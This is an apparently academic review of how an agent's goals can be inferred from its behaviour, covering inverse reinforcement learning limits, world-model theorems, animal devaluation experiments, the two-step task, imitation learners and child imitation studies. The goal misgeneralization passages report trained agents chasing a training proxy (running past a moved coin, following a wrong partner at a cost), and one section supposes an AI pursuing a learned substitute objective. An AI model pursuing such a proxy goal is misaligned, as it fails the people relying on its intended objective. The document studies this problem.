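When a wall blocks the mouse's direct path to the cheese but leaves a way round, the comparison rule makes the mouse walk into the wall and keep pushing. An observer who assumes that the mouse acts optimally has to conclude that it prefers standing by the wall to walking round to the cheese. Allowing for bad planning makes it possible to say instead that the mouse wants the cheese but doesn't know how to get there.

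*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an agent's behaviour does not rule out any reward without an assumption about how the agent plans. The paper describes an agent by a reward *R* and a planning rule *p*, which turns any reward into a policy. The pair explains a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Every reward can be part of such a pair, because one possible planning rule ignores the reward and always returns π.

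An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out, and show that three absurd explanations are always about as simple as any explanation can be. For the mouse, they are:

- It wants nothing, and its planning rule is to make exactly these moves.
- It gets a reward of 1 for each move it actually makes and 0 for any other, and always takes the highest immediate reward.
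- It gets −1 for each move it actually makes and 0 for any other, and always takes the lowest immediate reward.

In the proof, any pair that explains the policy can be used to compute it by applying the planning rule to the reward. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs, so each is at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation. This assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could have a one-character name for any pair. Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a sensible account of a human would be much longer, because it would have to specify every bias and its size, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this claim with examples and state it as a conjecture.

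Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish an objective from its opposite. A mouse that hates cheese but always does the worst possible job of avoiding it moves exactly like a mouse that loves cheese and plans well, and the two descriptions are about equally long. Observing the mouse in more environments doesn't help, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour in all of them.

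This result is less damaging for the mouse than for a human being. "Take a shortest route to the cheese" has no biases to list, so it is also very short, and simplicity at least does not count against it. The absurd explanations are also somewhat less troubling here. With walls allowed, there are too many situations to list the moves, so a short program for "wants nothing, and makes exactly these moves" would have to compute each move, perhaps by finding a shortest route to the cheese. The supposedly indifferent mouse would then have a route-finder inside it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the division of a policy into a want and a way of planning is undetermined, but that division is partly a question of labels.

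Even after reading the code, we can describe the scoring program either as a good planner that values being near cheese or as a terrible planner that values being far from it. To rule out the second description we need a convention, for example that a system's objective is whatever its selection process favours. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. They infer that people must share some of them, since we often agree about what other people want and when they have made a mistake.

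The convention is easy to accept for a ten-line program but harder to apply to an imitator of a human driver, whose policy may combine the driver's aims and bad habits with errors in the copying.

Skalse and Abate fix a behavioural model and work out exactly which rewards remain possible given the agent's behaviour. They do this for agents that always act optimally, agents that choose better actions more often than worse ones, and agents that stay as random as they can while pursuing their reward. They also derive the exact conditions under which an agent can depart from each model without leading an observer to false conclusions about its reward. Most earlier analyses let the reward depend only on the current state, or on the state and the action, but Skalse and Abate let it depend on the next state as well, as shaped rewards do. They report that Chan and colleagues (2021) found large errors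 in the inferred reward when the behavioural model was wrong, and smaller errors as the model improved. An observer with a roughly correct account of an agent's competence may therefore learn something about its reward.

### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh assume that the agent always acts optimally, and ask how much a tester can learn by changing its surroundings. In one of their mazes, an agent takes the shortest route to square *x* from wherever it starts. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at square *y* and pass through *y* whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. A second maze shows that it does value *y*. In a third, it goes to *y* if *y* is at most four steps away and *x* is at least eleven. If the agent stays wherever it ends up and its discount factor is 0.8, *y* is worth at least 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 times as much as *x*.

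If the experimenter can build any environment, the following procedure recovers the whole reward function. It starts with a knockout tournament between states. The experimenter pairs the states and, for each pair, lets the agent either stay in one state or move to the other. The agent's choice shows which state it prefers, and the preferred states advance to the next round. With 25 cells as the states, the experimenter finds the best cell in five rounds and the worst in another five, then assigns them values of 1 and 0.

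In each remaining cell, the agent then chooses between staying there permanently and taking a gamble. The gamble sends it permanently to the best cell with some probability, and otherwise to the worst. Suppose a cell's true value is 0.3. The agent takes the gamble when the chance of the best cell is ½, so the value is below 0.5. It refuses at ¼, so the value is above 0.25, and accepts at ⅜, so the value is below 0.375. Each choice halves the remaining range. A single environment can offer a different gamble in every cell, so seven environments fix every value to within 0.01, bringing the total to 17. In general, for *d* states and a permitted error of ε, the number of environments grows only as fast as log(*d*/ε).

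The procedure depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent has a reward function that is not constant and stays the same in every environment.
- The reward depends only on the state the agent is in.
- The agent acts optimally in each new environment, so it must know how that environment works.
- The experimenter can build any environment with the given states, including ones with gambles and with jumps between distant cells.
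- The experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state, even those it never visits.

The second assumption rules out shaped rewards, because they generally depend on both the state the agent leaves and the one it enters. If rewards could depend on both, no choice of layout would rule them out as long as the discount stayed the same, because the potentials cancel along any route in any maze.

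Amin and Singh relax the last two assumptions. They simulated 10 by 10 mazes in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. On average, even the best of the 1,300 single-maze methods they tried was wrong by more than 5 points on its worst square. When several mazes are used, they recommend choosing each one to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, and prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, so that the inferred reward applies to new tasks. It observes that most earlier work had used one fixed environment.

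Acting optimally in unfamiliar environments is hard for an imitator, because behavioural cloning trains it only on the situations its demonstrator met. Suppose a tester who assumes optimality applies the comparison rule in a series of walled grids, with the cheese always in the same cell. Whenever the mouse gets stuck, the tester must conclude that no cell it could easily have walked to is better than the one it is in. Once the mouse has been stuck in enough different places, only constant rewards still fit its behaviour.

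In one sense this is the right answer, because there is no non-constant reward over cells that the comparison rule maximises in all of these grids. But the scoring program gives the same result if it ignores walls when counting distances. It still ranks outcomes, but it gets stuck in the same places as the comparison rule because its distances are wrong. The method therefore can't distinguish an imitator with no objective from one that has an objective but an inaccurate map.

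### What competence reveals about the world

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour in a known environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the reverse problem, where the goal is known and the environment is not. It gives a bound on how accurately an outsider can infer the environment from the policy of an agent that achieves multi-step goals.

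Their agent receives a goal along with the history of what has happened so far. A goal may be a chain of up to *n* sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several chains. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. If *n* is more than 1, an algorithm that only queries the policy can produce an estimate *P̂* with

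|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a step that succeeds 70% of the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate of the step's success probability is within 0.07 of the truth if the agent can handle chains of 101 sub-goals, and within 0.007 if it can handle chains of 10,001. Even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the longer chains give an estimate within about 0.02.

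The algorithm infers probabilities from the mouse's choices between two alternatives. Suppose part of the floor is icy, so that a step to the right succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the mouse where it was. The tester gives the mouse a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It must attempt the step ten times, returning to the same spot each time, and either succeed at most *r* times or succeed more than *r* times. Its first move commits it to one of the two. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A mouse that knows the probability of success will therefore choose "more than *r*" for every *r* up to 6 and "at most *r*" from 7 upwards. The tester sees it switch at 7 out of 10 and estimates the probability as 0.7. A mouse with δ above zero may switch a little early or late, which is why the bound depends on δ.

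Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of their agents failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer chains.

The theorem does not apply to agents that only pursue goals they must achieve in the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of such an agent, even a perfect one, reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. To reach a neighbouring cell in one step, the mouse needs to know which move gives it the best chance, but not whether that chance is 90% or 50%.

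*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to partly observable environments. The proof requires δ to be below ½, because an agent that needed only half the best success rate could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative chains are enough, and that the error then falls faster as the chains get longer.

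The extension to partial observability covers even worlds where every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the real states. After its first move, the agent can wander at random until it has made the required attempts, so it only needs to know which alternative is more likely. It may therefore achieve a goal without knowing that it has.

### Predicting choices after a change

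Even if an agent knows exactly what its actions do in one environment, an observer may be unable to predict what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* illustrates this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments. The patients belong to five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart.

| Type | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
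|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Fails | Works |
| 2 | Poor | Fails | Works |
| 3 | Poor | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Good | Works | Works |
| 5 | Poor | Fails | Fails |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so an AI whose goal is to cure as many people as possible chooses treatment 1. If every patient also takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure good, nothing changes for types 1 and 4. But the data do not show how types 2, 3 and 5 would respond to either treatment with good blood pressure, and the AI's world model may contain any answer.

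In one model, treatment 1 would now work for types 3 and 5, and treatment 0 would work for none of the three types. Treatment 1 then cures 80% of all patients and treatment 0 cures 20%. In another model, treatment 0 would work for all three types and treatment 1 for none, so treatment 0 cures 80% and treatment 1 cures 40%. Both models match everything the observer has seen, but treatment 1 is the better choice in the first and treatment 0 in the second.

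The observer can still calculate a range. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already good, treatment 1 cures everyone and treatment 0 cures half, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 20 percentage points overall. The other 60% of patients could raise or lower this lead by up to 60 points. So the AI may believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better. The observer could exclude a choice only if the known lead were larger than the share of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes. Watching the AI in further environments can narrow the range. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, its earlier behaviour excludes neither choice.

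These calculations assume that the AI wants what the observer is measuring. It might instead have learned a substitute, such as its own notion of a healthy patient. If the substitute counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the real measure does, the worst case for treatment 1 grows from a 40-point disadvantage to 64 points, and the worst case for treatment 0 from 80 to 82. If the observer doesn't know how the substitute relates to the real measure, both worst cases become 100 points, and the observer can't infer anything about the AI's next choice from its past behaviour. A tester who doesn't know an imitator's objective is in the same position, unless something else connects that objective to the demonstrator's.

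### What a policy determines and what a system contains

All of these methods compute their result from a policy, so they give the same result for every system with that policy. The either-or questions about the ice have eleven answers, one for each value of *r* from 0 to 10. A program could store these answers as a list, with "more than" seven times and then "at most" four times, along with an instruction to keep returning to the icy spot and stepping right. The tester's algorithm would recover the probability 0.7 from this program's behaviour, although the number is not written in the program and the program never uses it to predict anything.

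Recovering a reward from an agent's behaviour does not show that the agent represents that reward. Amin and Singh's procedure uses the agent's choices in 25 cells in each of 17 environments, or 425 choices in total. If a table held the 425 choices that a cheese-seeking agent would make, the procedure would return that agent's reward to within 0.01, even though the table contains no reward and ranks nothing. A tester could rule out such a table by drawing environments at random from a set too large to store, but this would not rule out a program that handles all of them by passing arrows.

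Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses a world model to plan. *Math for AI safety* makes a similar point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which concerns agents that keep succeeding when someone changes what causes what in their environment. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep cooling a room that is already too cold. If an agent copes with enough such changes, an outsider can reconstruct a model of the relevant causes and effects from its policy. But the theorem, according to the survey, "says nothing about how, or whether, that model is represented inside the agent". *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* likewise uses its causal models to track what an AI does and makes no claim about how the AI is built.

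A system competent at enough different tasks must have the relevant information somewhere inside it, because its policy depends on what is inside. This is a good reason to examine the system's internals. But the information may be spread across thousands of separate rules, each covering a few cases, which would not amount to a representation of the objective.

Imitators also pose a difficulty of their own. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the agent receives a goal as input. For example, the tester asks for ten attempts with at most six successes, and the agent tries to provide them. An imitator trained on the cheese-seeking planner does not take a goal as input. It has one way of behaving, and the tester wants to know what objective, if any, produces that behaviour.

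When the goal is unknown, different combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same choice. Suppose a mouse picks whichever of two boxes has the higher expected value, where one may hold cheese and the other may hold nuts. It will make the same choice if it thinks the cheese is 80% likely to be there and values it at 1, or thinks it 40% likely and values it at 2, because the expected value is 0.8 either way. A tester who knows the mouse's beliefs can infer its values from its choices, as with Amin and Singh's gambles, and one who knows its values can infer its beliefs, as with the either-or questions. With an imitator, the tester initially knows neither its beliefs nor its values. It may be reasonable to assume that the imitator's beliefs, if it has any, are accurate in the environment where it was trained. But different objectives often lead to the same actions there, and the assumption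 may no longer hold in a new environment where they would lead to different actions.

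## Tests that separate goals from habits

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that fits everything an agent does. Psychologists who study animals have usually asked narrower questions, such as why a hungry rat presses a lever that delivers food. The rat may press because it wants the food, or because past rewards have made pressing a habit. Both explanations predict the same presses during training. To choose between them, the experimenter needs a *behavioural dissociation*, a change after which the two explanations predict different actions.

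Suppose a mouse at a fork always turns left, towards cheese, rather than right, towards nuts. It may have stored a response ("at the fork, turn left"), or it may evaluate outcomes ("left leads to cheese, and cheese is better than nuts"). If someone then makes cheese disgusting to the mouse, somewhere away from the fork, the stored response doesn't change. On its next visit, a mouse that relies on that response will turn left again, while a mouse that evaluates outcomes will turn right.

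### Devaluing the food

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports a test of this kind on hungry rats. The rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received a second food whatever they did. One group then acquired an aversion to the food from the lever, and a control group acquired an aversion to the other food. When the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything, the first group pressed less than the control group.

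The free food controls for the possibility that illness might put a rat off pressing in general. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*) created the aversion by pairing food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Both groups developed an aversion, so a general loss of appetite would have affected both. The illness also has to happen away from the lever, or the rats might learn not to press it.

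The last stage withholds food so that the pellet never follows the response once the rat dislikes it (Bouton, 2021, *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*). If food were delivered, each press would bring an unpleasant taste, and a rat with only a stored response would gradually stop pressing. Balleine and colleagues observed how quickly this can happen. They trained 16 rats to perform two actions in a row for sucrose solution and then gave half of them an aversion to it. In a test without sucrose, the aversion reduced the second action but not the first. When the sucrose returned, the rats with the aversion cut down on both actions within a 30-minute session.

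Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. If the control group's aversion had been weaker, that alone might have explained why those rats pressed more.

This test does detect habits. According to Bouton, rats that can press at any time may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses, and then keep pressing for pellets they would refuse to eat. But rats that earned pellets only while a 30-second tone was on still pressed less for devalued pellets after about 1,054 rewarded presses. The difference seems to depend on how predictable the food is. A habit developed when every tone brought a pellet, but not when only half did. The same behaviour can therefore have different mechanisms at different stages of training, and the amount of training does not show which mechanism is producing it. A test on an imitator likewise applies only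 to the version tested.

### Passing without planning

A rat that passes has used the current value of the food, but it need not have traced the consequences of pressing step by step. It could use a *successor representation*, a stored table of how often each state leads to each other state, with later visits counting for less. If *M*(*x*, *y*) is the entry for reaching state *y* from state *x*, and *r*(*y*) is the reward in *y*, then the value of *x* is

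*V*(*x*) = Σ *M*(*x*, *y*) *r*(*y*),

where the sum runs over all states *y*. As *Reward Bases* (2024) points out, an agent that has stored *M* can recompute every value at once when the rewards change.

Suppose the mouse chooses between two entrances, each leading through a passage to a room. The left room has cheese worth 10 and the right room has nuts worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, a room two steps away has an entry of 0.9² = 0.81, so the left entrance is worth 8.1 and the right one 3.24. If cheese becomes worthless, the left entrance drops to 0 and the mouse goes right, as a planner would. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) proposes that the brain could learn such values by the simple error-correcting method usually associated with habits.

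To rule out this rival explanation, the experimenter can leave the rewards alone and change what leads where. The experimenter swaps the rooms at the ends of the two passages, then starts the mouse in the passages so that it discovers the swap without going through the entrances. A planner combines the new information with what it already knows and chooses the right-hand entrance. The stored entries for the entrances have not been updated, so they still favour the left. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes an experiment on people with this structure, which used sequences of three stimuli in place of entrances, passages and rooms. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021), people have some difficulty with such changes.

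The successor representation keeps rewards separate from predictions and uses them to rank the options, so it represents an objective even though it does not plan. This makes it a weak alternative to the explanation that an imitator represents an objective. A stronger alternative is a rule such as "if the food from this lever has made you ill, leave the lever alone", which could come from experience with other foods and levers. The experimenter could rule it out by changing the food's value in another way, such as by letting the rat eat its fill.

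### When an animal or a person fails

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, state two conditions for passing a devaluation test. The agent must know that the action produces the outcome, and it must be able to evaluate the outcome in light of its present needs and use that evaluation to decide. An agent that fails may lack either ability, or may have both and be overruled by a strong habit.

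A subject that fails the test may also not know that the outcome has lost its value. In earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues describe, rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session and then became ill. Only those that tasted the sucrose again before the test pressed less. The others apparently needed to taste it to learn that they now disliked it. Robert Rescorla found that rats could adjust without this extra taste, and Balleine and colleagues suggest that this depends on how close the action is to the food. In their own two-action experiment, rats changed the action nearer the sucrose without tasting it again but changed the earlier action only after tasting it, so the same rat can pass the test on one action and fail it on another.

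A simpler problem with testing people is that they may still want the reward. In several studies, participants pressed keys to earn snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Many kept pressing for that snack, and some researchers concluded that they had formed a habit after a single day of training. But a person who is full may want a snack for later. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, replaced the snacks with money, so that the devalued outcome cost participants money. Of 107 people, 71 clearly changed their behaviour and 36 changed it much less. Those 36 also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the other 71 did, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions. Across all participants, behaviour changed more when the devaluation had worked better, although the correlation was modest (0.32). Three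 days of training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation than one day did, and de Wit and colleagues had already failed five times to produce habits by extending training.

### The two-step task

Devaluation usually gives one result per subject and is hard to repeat. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which the values keep changing. On each of 201 trials, each of 17 people chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second stage 70% of the time and to the other symbol's second stage 30% of the time. At the second stage, they chose between two more options, each with a slowly changing chance of paying money.

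The informative trials are those where a symbol leads to its unusual second stage and the person then wins money. Someone using a *model-free* strategy, which repeats whatever choice was rewarded, will choose the same symbol again. Someone using a *model-based* strategy takes into account where each symbol usually leads, and so will tend to switch to the other symbol because it leads to that stage more often.

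Daw and colleagues found both patterns. Winning made people more likely to repeat their choice, reliably so in 14 of the 17 participants. This effect also depended on whether the transition had been usual or unusual, reliably in 10 of them. When they fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. An agent may therefore be partly goal-directed, and a test that returns only "goal" or "habit" would misdescribe it.

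However, the task gives people no reason to plan. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated the task and found that the best planner won on 55.7% of trials and the best model-free learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also reports that planning does not improve performance on it. A person who behaves in a model-free way on this task may be able to plan but have no need to.

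### Habits that look like planning

Researchers who wanted to use the task with animals had to make planning more worthwhile. Akam and colleagues studied a simplified version in which first choice A leads to place *a*, and B to place *b*, 80% of the time. One place gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they swap every 50 trials. Planning raises the winning rate from 59.4% to 64.9% in this version, but the changes also let learners that don't plan produce the planner's pattern.

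The first such learner is the simplest one, which strengthens rewarded choices and ignores transitions. When it has strong evidence for the better choice, it usually makes that choice and will probably repeat it. A planner should repeat its choice after a usual transition with a win or an unusual transition without one. Trials with a correct choice end in one of these two results 80% of the time, compared with 20% for trials with a wrong choice. The learner therefore tends to repeat its choice after these results, although it isn't responding to them. A statistical correction for the tendency to repeat correct choices removes this flaw in the analysis.

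A different kind of learner gets past the corrected analysis too. It follows four fixed rules: after a win in *a*, choose A; after a win in *b*, choose B; after a loss in *a*, choose B; after a loss in *b*, choose A. Akam and colleagues call this *reward-as-cue*, because the last result serves as a signal for the next choice, like a traffic light. Except just after the places exchange roles, these rules pick the better option 80% of the time. A correct choice wins with probability 0.68 and a wrong one with probability 0.32, so the learner wins about

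0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 ≈ 61%

of the time, which is better than the simple learner. To detect it, the tester can look further back. Only the last trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's choice also reflects earlier trials, with gradually less weight.

The *latent-state* learner closes this gap. It assumes the world is in one of two conditions, "*a* is the good place" or "*b* is the good place", and updates their probabilities after each trial. If it starts at even odds, one win in *a* raises the probability of the first condition to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%, ignoring the small chance that the places exchange roles in between. It then usually chooses A if the first condition is more likely and B if the second is, without predicting where either choice leads. Yet it wins about as often as the planner, and its choices depend on past trials in nearly the same way. Akam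 and colleagues could tell the two apart by checking which model fitted the choices better, but they had 10,000 simulated trials per session. They expect this to be harder with real subjects, who complete fewer trials and may mix strategies.

They also suggest a better test, reversing the transitions so that A usually leads to *b*. The latent-state learner's fixed link between the good place and the right choice then fails, while a planner that keeps track of the transitions can adjust. But after enough trials with both kinds of reversal, a learner could form another habit, with a fixed choice for each of the four combinations of good place and current transitions.

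Akam and colleagues think these rival explanations are unlikely to account for most results from people, who complete about 200 trials and have had the task explained to them. Animals that train for much longer have more opportunity to find such rules. Imitators trained on many demonstrations are more like these animals, because any regularity in the data that predicts the demonstrator's next action can lower the training loss.

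### Moving the coin

A neural network usually stops learning when its training ends, so a tester cannot then create an aversion by inducing illness, as experimenters do with animals. The tester can instead change the network's surroundings so that two things that always occurred together in training no longer occur together.

The best-known early example is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022). They trained agents by reinforcement, not imitation, on a video game called CoinRun. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end. In a similar maze game, a mouse trained with cheese always in the top right corner still went there after the cheese had moved. Placing the coin randomly in only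 a few per cent of training levels made agents much more likely to collect it.

The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so they had not lost their skill. But the test only separates two candidate targets, the coin and the end of the level, and does not separate either from a stored response. An agent following the rule "run right, and jump when something is in the way" would run past the coin just as an agent with the objective of reaching the end would. An agent that does collect the moved coin could also be following a rule, "move towards any coin in view". To exclude that rule, a tester could place the coin where the agent can reach it only by first moving away from it, although a program that works outward from the coin, marking each position with an arrow to the next step on a route there, would still pass.

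Later work found the same kind of failure in other systems. In one example collected by Shah and colleagues (2022), an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it even though it was losing reward. Throughout its training, following the expert had meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

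### Testing what a model learns next

Another way to address the problem of the frozen network is to train it further. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) train an existing model on a small amount of data from a new task and observe how it generalises. If the model's representations are organised around some underlying structure, it should generalise from the new data in ways consistent with that structure.

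"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (Vafa et al., 2025) describes a model trained to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately. The model was then trained a little further to predict the forces on the planets. Its force predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formulas that best fitted them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model could therefore predict orbits accurately without organising its knowledge around a single law of force.

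Vafa and colleagues tested for models of the world, but their method could be adapted to test for objectives. A tester could train the grid imitator further on a few situations in which the demonstrator now avoids the cheese. Making the scoring program pick the largest distance instead of the smallest changes its behaviour in all 600 situations, while changing a few entries in the lookup table does not affect the others. If the imitator starts avoiding the cheese everywhere, it is probably not a lookup table.

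The comparison rule could also explain a change that appears everywhere at once, since reversing the rule reverses every move. But the reversed rule and a program that searches for the greatest distance from the cheese behave differently at the edge of the grid. If the mouse is against the left wall with the cheese to its right in the same row, the reversed rule sends it left, into the wall, while the distance-seeking program sends it up or down. A tester could leave such positions out of the further training and then observe what the imitator does in them.

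Like devaluation in rats, this kind of test has a weakness, because its result depends on how the subject learns. A short period of further training might change only the last layers of a network and leave an objective elsewhere in it untouched. A failure to generalise is therefore weak evidence that the network had no objective.

### Imitators with a known mechanism

Researchers cannot check the conclusions of these experiments against the truth, because nobody knows for certain how the rat or the network chooses. Designers do know how some imitators choose, because they built them to learn a reward from demonstrations and use it to select each action. These imitators therefore rank outcomes by construction. A tester can compare them with imitators that only map situations to actions.

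In *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022) built such an imitator, IMPLANT, on top of a method called GAIL. GAIL trains one network to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the imitator's, and trains a second network, the policy, to maximise a reward based on the first network's output. GAIL normally discards this reward after training, but IMPLANT keeps it. In a task with a simulated robot called Hopper, the policy proposes 20 possible first actions. IMPLANT simulates each for 50 steps and adds up the learned rewards along the way, plus an estimate of later rewards. It takes the first action with the highest total, then repeats the process at the next step.

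The table gives average scores for Hopper, on which the demonstrator scores 3,570. In the second test, the imitators trained with an extra input that switched on whenever the robot was moving fast, and the testers then disabled that input. In the third, random noise disturbed the robot's movements.

| Imitator | Consults a reward when acting | Normal conditions | Extra input disabled | Strong motor noise |
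|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | No | 127 | 203 | 179 |
| GAIL policy | No | 3,506 | 1,733 | 598 |
| Planner with random proposals | Yes | 319 | 362 | 160 |
| IMPLANT | Yes | 3,633 | 3,642 | 596 |

The cloned policy, which had only four demonstrations to learn from, already fails under normal conditions, so its low scores elsewhere are no use for calibrating the tests. The GAIL policy and IMPLANT are a better comparison because they score almost equally under normal conditions. When the extra input is disabled, IMPLANT loses nothing, while the GAIL policy loses about half its score on average, though its five runs varied widely. Under strong noise, both do equally badly.

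The planner with random proposals uses the same kind of learned reward as IMPLANT but without the trained policy. It ranks outcomes, yet it scores about a tenth of what the demonstrator does because it lacks a good supply of actions to choose from. It would be wrong to infer from this low score that the planner has no objective.

Passing the test does not prove that an imitator has an objective either. A GAIL policy that never saw the extra input scores 3,506, so any policy that ignored the input would also pass. To rule out such a policy, the tester would need a change that could mislead it too. IMPLANT also uses a simulator, so its advantage may come from foresight as much as from the reward. The reward measures how closely the behaviour resembles the demonstrator's, so even an imitator that certainly has an objective may not have the demonstrator's objective.

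Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, made a closer comparison using a small real car that had to follow a track after a single demonstration. The first version used a GAIL policy. The second planned with the same reward and value estimates that GAIL had learned. The third, MPAIL, planned during training as well, so it learned a different reward.

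| Version | Average distance from the track | Largest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL policy | 0.56 m | 1.29 m | 0.37 m/s |
| Same reward, with planning | 0.37 m | 1.28 m | 0.30 m/s |
| MPAIL | 0.17 m | 0.76 m | 0.70 m/s |

Planning with the same reward reduced the average error by about a third, but left the largest error unchanged and made the car slower. The rest of MPAIL's advantage came mainly from learning a better reward. So the clearest available comparison between consulting a reward and not consulting it shows a moderate difference that a tester could easily mistake for a difference in skill.

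The gap was more obvious in a simulation in which cars had to reach a point 10 metres east and 10 metres north of the origin. All the demonstrations began within a metre of the origin, but Han and colleagues started the test cars anywhere in a 40-metre square, facing in random directions. The planner reached the goal from many more places than the policies did, although it looked at most 3 metres ahead. Many cars driven by GAIL or cloned policies started near the demonstrations and never left that area, often just because they were facing the wrong way. The planner kept its advantage when it had to learn how the car moved, so the advantage did not depend on being given that information.

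A simple rule of turning towards the goal and driving would pass this test from every starting place. A wall across the direct route would stop it, as it stops the comparison rule. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Han and colleagues changed the goal, which would be the closest equivalent of devaluation. Their results show that robustness tests can separate imitators that use a reward from equally skilled ones that don't, but that these tests miss an unskilled imitator that has an objective. The results do not show how often a policy without an objective would pass.

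### How far a series of tests can go

So far, ruling out each rival explanation has required another test, and a more elaborate rival could still account for the results. Moore's theorem implies that this can continue indefinitely.

The tests can still change what it is reasonable to believe. Suppose a tester initially thinks it 50% likely that an imitator evaluates outcomes, 40% likely that it has a simple stored response, 9% likely that it follows something like the reward-as-cue rules, and 1% likely that it has a latent-state policy. An imitator that evaluates outcomes will pass every test if it is skilled enough. If the imitator passes a test that excludes the stored response, the probability that it evaluates outcomes rises to 50/60, or 83%. If it also passes one that excludes the reward-as-cue rules, that probability rises to 50/51, or 98%. Neither test excludes the latent-state policy,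 whose probability rises from 1% to 2% and remains low only because it started low.

The result depends heavily on the initial probabilities, which the tester has to defend. A latent-state policy deserves far more than 1% if the imitator trained on thousands of reversals. It deserves less if the change in the test never occurred in training, because nothing would have taught the imitator the right response. The most useful tests therefore use changes that were absent from the training data and that the tester chose before seeing any results. A rival explanation built afterwards to fit the results would need a separate entry for each test, while an evaluated outcome covers them all.

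Some rival explanations are no less likely after this process. A tester who starts out thinking that the arrow-passing program and one that compares distances are equally likely will still think so after any number of tests on walled grids.

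## Copying an action or copying its aim: children, apes and models trained on weak players

Copying a demonstrator's actions and pursuing its aim lead to the same behaviour unless the demonstrator makes a mistake or a constraint forces it to do something awkward. If the planner slips and steps away from the cheese, an imitator that copies movements will step away too, but one that is after the cheese will not. Psychologists have used demonstrators' mistakes to tell the two apart since the 1990s, mostly with children too young to say what they think an adult is trying to do.

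### Failed attempts

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested 40 children aged 18 months with five toys they could not have seen before. One was a small dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard at both ends. Another was a box with a recessed button that sounded a buzzer when pressed with a stick. Ten children watched an adult complete each act three times. Another ten watched the adult try and fail three times. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. He showed no disappointment. Each child then had 20 seconds with the toy.

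Children who had seen only failed attempts performed the intended act in 40 of 50 trials, and those who had seen it completed did so in 38 of 50. Children who had seen no demonstration did so in 12, and those who had watched the adult handle the toys without attempting the act did so in 10.

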